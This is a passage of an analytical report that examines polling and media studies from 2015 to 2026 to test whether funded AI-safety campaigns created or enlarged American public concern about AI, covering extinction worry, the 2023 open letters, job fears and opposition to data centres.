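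The 44% is also weak evidence of how much people were already thinking about AI risk. Three in ten of Monmouth's respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". Before the question about the human race, interviewers had asked everyone about armed drones that choose which buildings to attack, robot nurses that give out medicine, and machines that run safety at nuclear plants. After those questions, it was easy to answer "somewhat worried". Many respondents were ready to worry about AI if someone raised it, but may not have thought about it before the call.

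### Hopeful majorities, 2017 to 2022

Most American polls over the next few years had more positive results, and these are the accusers' best evidence from the period. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the most detailed of them in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter *General attitudes toward AI* also cites polls by Morning Consult and by Gallup with Northeastern University. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) both include results from before 2023. The exception is a 2019 poll by the political analyst Scott Rasmussen and the firm HarrisX, which Palmer (2019) covered in the Daily Mail.

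| Date and sample | Who ran or commissioned it | What people had to judge | Hopeful | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Americans | Morning Consult | Continuing AI research | 51% support | 31% oppose |
| 2018, Americans | Northeastern University and Gallup | AI's effect on work and life over ten years | 77% positive | 23% negative |
| June 2018, 2,000 Americans | Center for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Developing AI further | 41% support | 22% oppose |
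| April 2019, 1,004 registered voters | Scott Rasmussen and HarrisX | Whether AI threatens the human race | 43% no | 57% at least somewhat |
| 2020, Americans | Research!America, with Zogby Analytics | Which matters more, AI's potential or its risks to one's own life | About 52% potential | About 33% risks |
| 2021, US adults | Pew Research Center | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 18% more excited | 37% more concerned |
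| 2022, US adults | Pew Research Center | The same | 15% more excited | 38% more concerned |

The public was not panicking about AI when 77% expected it to improve work and life. If people later turned against AI, something changed their minds, and those who blame funded campaigns can reasonably ask what it was.

But differences in the questions account for much of the contrast with 2015. The Northeastern figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the mixed answer that 43% chose when Monmouth offered it. The hopeful answers also came from people who were worried about the economy. According to the foreword to the Northeastern University and Gallup policy brief, a majority saw AI as a great threat to it. The university had its own reason to stress both findings, since the study was about how higher education should respond.

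Zhang and Dafoe also presented AI gently. Before asking whether people supported it, they described it as a technology already used for five everyday purposes, drawn at random from a list that included translation and diagnosing disease. Even so, fewer than half supported it, and 28% were neutral. More than eight in ten agreed that AI and robots need careful management, close to the 88% who said so in the European Union a year before.

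The survey was run by the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The center also had a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund for further surveys. It arguably had as strong a motive to find alarm as any sponsor of the period, but it found little. Respondents each rated five of 15 possible global risks over the next ten years, and they put harm from AI among the less likely and less severe. Only 12% thought that the eventual effect of machines with high-level intelligence would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21% expected it to be bad on balance.

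In early 2019, researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI wrote that the gap between the public and some experts on catastrophic risk made the subject "a fruitful area for efforts to educate the public". Those who say the alarm was manufactured could fairly quote this as evidence that researchers close to the donors thought the public was not worried enough and wanted someone to change that.

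Three months after that report, 57% of registered voters told Rasmussen and HarrisX that AI was at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. That was three points higher than in November 2018, according to *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), a difference within the sampling error of two polls that size. Rasmussen asked whether there was any threat at all, while Zhang and Dafoe had asked about harm within ten years and then about the overall outcome. A person can see some threat and still expect things to turn out well. Only 16% called the threat very serious, the same share as had been very worried in 2015 and close to Zhang and Dafoe's 12%. In these years, between an eighth and a sixth of Americans seem to have held strong fears about human survival, and a much larger group reported mild ones.

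Research!America, which promotes medical research, asked people to choose between AI's "tremendous potential" to improve their lives and its "significant risks" to their quality of life. The risks it named were lost jobs, lost privacy and misused data, so the result doesn't measure concern about extinction. The date of the first survey is also slightly uncertain, because the article's text and one chart give 2020, but the source line of another chart gives August 2023.

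At least one poll sponsor came from the opposite political camp to the safety donors. The Charles Koch Foundation, set up by a libertarian industrialist, paid for a survey of 1,900 adults in March 2020. The University of Delaware reported that respondents who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were especially likely to feel hopeful about AI.

Pew, a non-partisan research organisation with no stake in AI policy, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. This is the most valuable poll question of the period because Pew has kept asking it. In 2021, people who were mainly concerned already outnumbered those who were mainly excited by two to one, though the largest group, 45%, felt both equally. The results barely changed in 2022, but in 2023 the share who were mainly concerned jumped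 to 52%.

### The same question in 2015 and January 2023

From 26 to 30 January 2023, Monmouth asked a new sample of 805 adults the same questions it had used in 2015, again at its own expense (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2023). The results offer the best before-and-after comparison for fear of extinction, because the wording is identical and the second poll came two months before the pause letter.

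| | April 2015 | January 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about the human race | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| Very worried about the human race | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% | +2 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the 2015 poll and 5.7 for the 2023 poll. The margin for the difference is about 6.5 points (the square root of 3.1² + 5.7²), so the true rise was probably between 4.5 and 17.5 points. Monmouth adjusted for sample design in 2023 but not in 2015, so the 2015 margin is a little too narrow. Widening it in the same proportion gives a margin of about 7.7 points for the difference, which still leaves a rise of at least three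 points.

Changes to the questionnaire might explain a few points of the rise, but probably not all of it. In 2023 Monmouth added questions about ChatGPT, students' cheating, facial recognition and a federal regulator for AI, and asked them all before the question about the human race. The three questions whose answers hardly changed came before any of the new ones. But people also heard about ChatGPT and cheating before they were asked about robot nurses and delivery trucks, and they were no more hostile to the nurses than in 2015 and slightly friendlier to the trucks.

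If the rise is mostly real, fear of extinction grew while fear for jobs did not, as the enlargement claim predicts. But the accusers have difficulty identifying the funding behind the rise. The main candidate is Open Philanthropy's funding of Kurzgesagt's YouTube films. YouTube is most popular with young people, yet worry about the human race rose only from 42% to 46% among adults under 35, compared with 12 points in each of the older groups. These subsamples are small, so the contrast is only suggestive.

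News about AI in general is a more plausible cause, but it doesn't fit the data perfectly either. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, and 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT two months after its release. But people who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, just as in 2015, so worry must have grown even among people who paid AI little attention. ChatGPT may not have been the main cause either, because Rasmussen's 57% suggests that worry was already near its 2023 level in 2019, although that poll surveyed registered voters and asked a different question.

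Monmouth's new question about regulation also provides a baseline for the politicisation claim. In January 2023, before either of that year's open letters appeared, 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans.

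## What did the 2023 open letters do to news coverage and opinion?

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the first week of August 2023. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Pew surveyed 11,201 people in August, so sampling error can't account for the 14-point rise. From 2021 to 2026, the concerned share never changed by more than two points between any other two consecutive Pew surveys.

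Anyone who believes campaigns created the alarm therefore has to explain these eight months in particular, when safety groups were still spending little on reaching the public but two of them published open letters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Pew finds 38% more concerned than excited |
| February 2023 | The New York Times publishes its columnist's conversation with the Bing chatbot |
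| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | Time publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 31 July to 6 August 2023 | Pew finds 52% more concerned than excited |

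ChatGPT came out shortly before Pew's December survey, so some respondents had already heard of it or tried it when 38% said they were mainly concerned.

### Who signed, and what they believed

FLI asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, as quoted in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025). If the laboratories refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Techdirt reports that FLI also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us".

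More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March, Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Within two months it had over 50,000 signatures, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The best-known signatories were Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president.

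Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know why the less famous experts had signed the letter. They emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and its reasons were wrong. One signer, who asked for anonymity, had not read the whole letter.

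These signatories worried mainly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, users growing attached to chatbots, and companies releasing software that nobody understands. They signed to get developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted". A few feared extinction, including James Koppel, a software researcher who said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take AI risks more seriously.

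Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed took part, and signers with doubts may have been keener to explain themselves. But Weiss-Blatt, the letter's harshest critic, also says that many signers did not believe AI posed an existential risk. This weakens the idea that donors had converted the experts, since most of those interviewed had brought their own concerns to the letter. It also supports a different complaint, that newspaper readers who saw a long list of eminent names under a warning about losing control of civilisation could easily have concluded that all these experts feared the same thing.

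A week after the FLI letter, Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warned about AI for many years, went much further. In Time, he called for an end to all large training runs and for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At the start of May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His research on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible and had won him the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

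Unlike FLI, the Center for AI Safety asked for nothing specific. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words because the signers didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

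More than 350 people signed at first, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* also lists the California congressman Ted Lieu and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The sentence they signed mentions no problem with AI except extinction, so they can't easily say, as Vardi could in March, that they signed because of other problems. Some may have thought extinction was very unlikely but still worth preventing.

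### How the news changed

Public attention to AI had already soared before FLI published its 2023 open letter. On 23 February 2023, Stewart (2023) reported in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT was attracting more Google search interest than Taylor Swift. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so Stewart could compare interest between subjects but could not count the searches.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. Their abstract describes this as a tenfold rise, but the averages give a little over sixfold. The sites were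 American, British and Indian, and the sample leaves out the New York Times and the Washington Post because of their paywalls.

Ryazanov and colleagues then used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as someone issuing a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one label connected with danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards. Warnings also tripled as a share of all labels.

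By these averages, articles with some danger language rose from about 50 a month (132 × 0.377) to about 377 (842 × 0.448). If their share of AI articles had stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 317. So roughly four fifths of the increase came from the greater volume of AI news, and one fifth from the larger share that used danger language.

Counting articles this way misses changes in how seriously they treated the danger, so two of the researchers read 400 sentences containing danger language, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

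If the letters had influenced reporters, we would expect to see more vague, large threats in the coverage. But everything from December to May is in the same half of the sample, so the pause letter's effect can't be separated from the effects of the Bing column, GPT-4 and Hinton's departure. The collection ended on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement, so it contains almost no coverage of that statement.

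*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reports that coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) came in bursts that coincided with technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Articles on regulation and security were concentrated in these bursts and were more neutral or negative in tone than articles about business. Journalists were evidently responding to events, but a product launch and an open letter a week apart would contribute to the same burst, so the bursts alone can't show how much coverage the letter caused.

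For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were actually about AI. Three academics read them and judged whether risk was central to the argument. Short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, were central to 31 articles, and hypothetical or existential risks to 11. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

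The number of articles began climbing in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, and the short-term articles increased most. One of the 11 long-term pieces, published in Göteborgs-Posten on 18 February, accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the paper ran a reply whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the reply, later worked on the study, so her colleagues coded that article to avoid a conflict of interest. Both sides of the dispute over extinction had therefore appeared in the Swedish press a month before FLI's letter.

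A small group wrote the articles on long-term risk, which partly fits the accusation that the alarm is manufactured. Academics wrote eight of them and co-wrote two more with people from industry. One mathematician wrote four. No politicians, representatives of non-governmental organisations or computer scientists wrote any, although computer scientists wrote more of the 74 articles overall than academics from any other discipline. So a few persistent people did much to keep existential risk in the Swedish debate, but they had little success in making it the main subject, even though Tegmark is Swedish and the country's media sometimes consult him as an expert.

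The imbalance is similar elsewhere. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classifies the risks in AI news from 27 countries. An article could deal with more than one kind of risk. Of the North American coverage sampled, 50.9% dealt with societal risks, 32.9% with legal risks and risks to rights, and 6.7% with existential risks. The existential share was 9.0% in Europe, among the highest of any region.

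By these figures, existential risk falls far short of being the subject of most articles, which contradicts a common version of the complaint about media panic. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a critique of alarmist rhetoric, maintains that existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks are downplayed. The critics have a better argument about prominence, because a count gives a short item on an inside page the same weight as Time's cover of 12 June 2023, which read "The End of Humanity". Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) observed that serious warnings about AI had not been reaching front pages or the evening news a year before. Extinction could therefore have become much more noticeable while remaining a minority subject.

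### Did money or famous names make the letters news?

The accusers can attribute the coverage to the preparation behind the letters. FLI staff personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. The Center for AI Safety found a sentence that rival companies could all accept and released it through the New York Times. Both organisations depended on wealthy donors, as Weiss-Blatt stressed. Without the two organisations, many of the same experts would probably have expressed their worries separately, at different times and with less effect.

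But the donors had been giving for years, and front-page warnings were still rare in the spring of 2022. By the spring of 2023, millions of people had started using a chatbot, and the heads of the companies that built such systems were now willing to call them dangerous in public.

The Times headline on the extinction statement, as quoted by Techdirt, was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", which mentions the signers but not the organiser. Baeza-Yates had already judged in March that the main signatories gave the pause letter "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued the pause letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Struckman and Kupiec conclude that the experts' signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous.

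Reporters had favoured a few well-known experts long before 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research by Brennen and others on thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Experts from industry also had an advantage over academics. A statement signed by Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives had the kind of backers reporters already favoured.

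Hinton's resignation comes closest to testing whether the alarm was organic or manufactured. A famous scientist left a famous company, with no petition or grant involved, and it was news around the world. Weiss-Blatt's history of the year's panic leaves it out, which is a serious omission because the resignation, like the Bing column, is one of the hardest events of that spring to attribute to donors.

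Some critics blame the companies instead. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, gives its executives influence over regulation, and distracts attention from copyright and surveillance. Media companies benefit as well. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis also examined the companies' role, using company websites, interviews with prominent technology figures and New York Times articles. He concluded that technology leaders and a media frenzy together built up the excitement about chatbots, and that panic was part of it.

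Commercial motives explain the May statement better than the March letter. Chief executives who signed the extinction statement in May promised nothing and appeared responsible. The pause proposed in the March letter would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model, so the letter would have been strange marketing for the company. If executives signed either document for commercial reasons, some of the alarm was manufactured, but not only by the safety donors.

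The letters' critics were also heard. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied to FLI with a statement calling for attention to concrete, present harms. Bruinsma and colleagues describe strong criticism of the focus on long-term risk, and coverage of short-term risk increased most in the Swedish newspapers.

The letters had some influence on what the news covered, though less than either their organisers or their accusers claimed. ChatGPT had made AI a leading news subject months earlier. The letters very probably helped to move the risk of extinction from specialist circles into ordinary news. Their organisers chose the timing and the form, but the letters were reported mainly because of who had signed them.

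The letters also drew politicians' attention. After they were published, Tegmark joined a US Senate forum on AI, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed a global "kill switch" for AI at the House of Lords. The politicisation claim predicts this kind of access, which may also have affected how important the public thought the issue was. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that Swedes came to regard issues as more important when the traditional news media covered them more.

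### What moved opinion?

*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tracked both news coverage and opinion in the Netherlands. The researchers surveyed the same people in January–February, March–April, July–August and September–October 2023, which covers the periods before, around and after the letters. The sample shrank from 1,212 people in the first of these rounds to 750 in the last. The researchers also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from major Dutch newspapers and news sites, and used software to classify each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. They could then estimate what coverage each person had probably seen, based on the outlets that person used.

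The news clearly made more people aware of ChatGPT. Among people who had not heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 45% of those with low exposure to the coverage and 54% of those with high exposure would learn of it by the next round. But the coverage did not become more negative during the year. Attention rose and then declined. People's views of what ChatGPT would do to society became slightly more positive, and those who had seen more negative coverage did not become measurably more negative.

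Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic, which is a burst of hostile public debate that makes a threat seem much larger than it is. This is evidence that the letters did not strongly affect opinion, at least in one country. The evidence is limited because someone can like ChatGPT and fear what later systems will do. The study also relied on people's own reports of which outlets they used and did not analyse what they saw on television.

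American polls from the same months don't form a series. In January, before either letter, Monmouth found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI's threat to the human race. In May, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, Reuters and Ipsos found that most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, which was the basis for Fortune's headline. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and 70% did, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

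The pollsters asked different questions, so those three results don't show that the letters drove a steady climb in concern. Monmouth asked how worried people were. YouGov asked whether people agreed with a sentence that experts had written to attract as many signatures as possible. Many people who rarely think about AI would agree that preventing extinction ought to be a priority. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also paid for the YouGov poll. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same wording to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed, so the answer depends heavily on who is asked. The polls do establish that a majority was already worried in January and remained so in May and July.

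Of these questions, only Pew's had the same wording before and after the letters. It was about AI in daily life and didn't mention extinction. Answers to Pew's other questions also suggest that people had ordinary uses in mind. In August, 53% thought AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, while 10% thought the reverse. For finding products and services online, 49% thought it helped more and 15% thought it hurt more. An abstract fear of human extinction would not produce such different answers about privacy and shopping, although people could have that fear as well.

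Concern rose both among Americans who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard only a little. Between the December and August surveys, the share who were mainly concerned went from 31% to 47% in the first group and from 39% to 58% in the second. The share of Americans who had heard a lot also rose, by seven points to 33%, but that group was the less concerned of the two in both surveys, so its growth alone would if anything have slightly lowered overall concern. Some of those who had heard a lot by August had not in December, but the size of the rise in both groups suggests that many Americans changed their minds.

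Those figures don't support the letters as the main cause. If reading expert warnings had made people worried, concern should have risen most among those who followed AI news most closely, but it rose by 16 points among them and by 19 among people who had heard a little. Direct experience of ChatGPT doesn't explain this pattern well either, since people who had heard little about AI were probably less likely to have used it. Broader influences, such as headlines, conversations and stories about cheating and lost jobs, seem to have reached both groups. The letters were among those influences, but surveys taken only in December and August can't measure how much they contributed.

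Differences by age don't show whether the letters raised concern either. In August, 61% of people aged 65 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 42% of those under 30. Older people probably rely more on traditional news, which would expose them to the letters, but they may also have had less practical use for a chatbot and so less reason to be excited.

Asking the public the same question every week or two could have separated these explanations. A jump at the end of March or in early June would have pointed to a letter, while a steady rise from December would have pointed to the technology and its general coverage. But GPT-4 came out only eight days before the pause letter, so a jump in late March would have been hard to attribute to either.

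Critics who explain the rise as a panic expect it to fade. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023), from the Center for Data Innovation, describes a cycle in which frightening claims build to a peak and fears then subside as people adopt the new tool and find it useful. But Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. A few weeks of publicity for two letters could have started the rise, but is unlikely to have kept the figure that high for three years on its own.

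The letters may account for a few points of the 14-point rise, which would support the claim that funded campaigns enlarged public alarm. There is less support for the claim that campaigns created the alarm, because a majority of Americans were already worried about human survival before FLI published its letter.

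## Has concern since 2023 followed the money, in size and in subject?

If donors' money produced public concern about AI, concern should have grown as giving did. Giving for AI safety rose to about $550 million in 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026, and most campaigns aimed at the public began in those two years.

Several pollsters repeated their questions during this period. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) extends Pew's series to June 2026, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) does the same for a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. YouGov (2025) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover less time.

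| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| The same, ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | – | 34% (December) | 47% (June) | – |
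| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March) |

### Concern while the budgets grew

Pew's figure reached 52% in August 2023, before safety groups were spending much on reaching the public. It then slipped to 50% over two years, and the Bentley-Gallup figure fell by nine points. This weakens Sacks's claim that $1 billion had manufactured Americans' distrust, because much of that distrust came before the large budgets, and it did not at first increase as spending grew.

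Someone who believes the alarm is manufactured could answer that concern would have faded without the campaigns. That fits Pew's steady figure, but the Bentley-Gallup figure fell.

A better defence is that the years of flat concern hardly test the effect of publicity, because most of the money went to research. Even the $5.8 million that FLI spent on media and outreach in 2025 comes to about two cents per American adult. The polls up to early 2025 are therefore evidence against the idea that the field's large total budget alarmed the public, but not much evidence about what a large advertising campaign could do.

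Pew's question also misses changes in intensity, because people who are already more concerned than excited give the same answer if they become terrified. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, asked how much people worried. Its Pulse survey questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. A randomly chosen respondent from that survey has a 59% chance of being more worried than one from an April 2023 survey, where 50% would mean no change. Compared with the survey of July to September 2024, the chance is only 51%.

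Worry grew somewhat between spring 2023 and summer 2024 and then almost levelled off, before most of the spending aimed at the public began. In 2025, 37% of respondents worried "only a little bit" about AI's effects and 19% did not worry at all. Rethink Priorities advises the kind of donors who fund AI safety, so it had no obvious motive to understate the worry.

The accusers' best evidence from before 2026 is in YouGov's polls, where concern about human extinction rose while concern about jobs did not. The share of people concerned that AI could end the human race was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Meanwhile, the share of workers concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI was 35%, the same as in July 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August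 2024 to 31%.

The enlargement claim predicts that fear of extinction will grow while fear for jobs does not. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself until humans lose control, is a plausible cause of that growth. A small non-profit in the AI safety world released it in April 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that it attracted media attention.

But the six-point rise from March to June is barely larger than the sampling error for two polls of this size. Other fears rose about as much in those three months. For example, the share of people very concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio) went from 58% to 63%. Pew also polled that June and found no rise in general concern.

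### What changed in 2026

The 2026 rise fits the accusers' claim better, at least in its timing. Frame fellows were posting videos from January to March, and FLI launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February. Quinnipiac's poll of 19 to 23 March found the 11-point rise shown in the table, and Gallup announced its eight-point rise in July. Pew's two-point rise could be chance. Feelings may also have grown stronger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

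One survey covers the months just after FLI's launch. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and interviewed 1,241 of them again between 16 June and 19 July. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative was 42% in the first round and 39% in the second. Among the people interviewed twice, the true change was probably between a fall of five points and a rise of two, according to Annenberg's full results. The share who had heard "a great deal" about AI fell from 27% to 22%. A campaign that spread alarm across the country, or just drew attention to AI, should have raised at least one of these figures.

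FLI had started advertising eight days before Annenberg's first interviews, so any immediate effect would already be in the first round. The campaign's five states also have only about 9% of the country's population. Even if 10% of people there had changed their minds, the national figure would have risen by less than one point, too little for Annenberg to detect.

But by the same arithmetic, the advertisements can't have caused Gallup's eight-point national rise, because they would have had to persuade nearly everyone in the five states. Since Annenberg found no further worsening of opinion after mid-February, much of the change that Gallup and Quinnipiac measured had probably happened before the campaign began.

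Creators' videos, unlike the advertisements, could reach the whole country, and their audience is young. If safety groups' videos had an effect, it should therefore appear among young adults, who are also the group whose views changed most. In Pew's surveys, concern among people under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell by nine, which is why the total looks steady.

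Yet half of the rise among under-30s had already happened by June 2025, when the creator programmes had barely started. The eight-point rise over the following year amounts to roughly four million people, since about 50 million Americans are aged 18 to 29. The Frame fellows' posts, ControlAI's two sponsored videos and Drew Spartz's popular video about an Anthropic experiment had about 20 million views between them. To explain the rise, one in five of those views would have had to come from a different young American whose view it changed for good. Other videos exist, and viewers talk to their friends, so some effect is likely, but it is hard to see how it could account for most of the rise.

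Work is a more obvious reason. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. On a similar question, Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share of young adults who expect AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

Older people grew more pessimistic about jobs as well. Among all adults, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% in two years in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in one year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in 11 months in Quinnipiac's. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's trend tables (2026).

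Many more people expect AI to destroy jobs than fear for their own, so they must have learned the fear largely from what they read and hear. Persuasion could therefore have played a part, but safety groups were far from the only ones talking about job losses. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the subject's prominence partly to new studies and to statements by AI company leaders.

More people were also using AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question in between. Greater use alone doesn't explain why opinion soured, because people who use AI a lot tend to like it more, so concern should have fallen. In Annenberg's second round, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used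 it in the past month. Young adults are an exception, since they use chatbots more than older people but are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society.

Opposition to new local data centres (the buildings full of computers on which AI runs) rose from 49% to 61% in four months, the largest change Annenberg found. The rise had little to do with AI's effects on society, and it occurred in both parties and every age group.

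That turn had started well before February 2026. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that 26% of voters opposed local data centres in March 2025, 52% that December and 65% in April 2026. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, found that 42% opposed a data centre near their home in August 2025 and 52% in early 2026. The figure was 71% in May, according to Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), and 75% by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

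Not all of this opposition to data centres is alarm about AI. In its April survey, Change Research used two versions of the question, only one of which mentioned that data centres power technologies such as AI. National opposition was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and the answers about local building hardly differed. Most opponents would apparently object to data centres whatever they were used for.

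### What people say they fear

The largest safety donors entered the field because of the risk of extinction. If their money had created the public's fears, extinction should rank near the top of them. The table collects recent American results, including one from Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026).

| Worry | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens human connection | 72% agree | Verasight, June 2026 |
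| AI will make personal information less secure | 71% expect this | Pew, February 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% expect this | Pew, June 2026 |
| Deepfakes | 63% very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
| Children's safety online | 61% expect a negative impact | Annenberg, June–July 2026 |
| Dependence on technology | 50% very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
| Loss of human creativity and drive | 49% very concerned | YouGov, June 2025 |
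| Household utility costs | 38% expect a negative impact | Annenberg, February–March 2026 |
| The end of the human race | 16% very concerned, another 27% somewhat | YouGov, June 2025 |

The polls' questions differ too much for small gaps between their results to matter. Comparing answers within YouGov's poll is more reliable, because the same people answered on the same scale. Three or four times as many were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence or lost creativity as about extinction. In another YouGov survey, about technology in general, 83% of Americans were concerned about privacy and 41% about the end of the human race.

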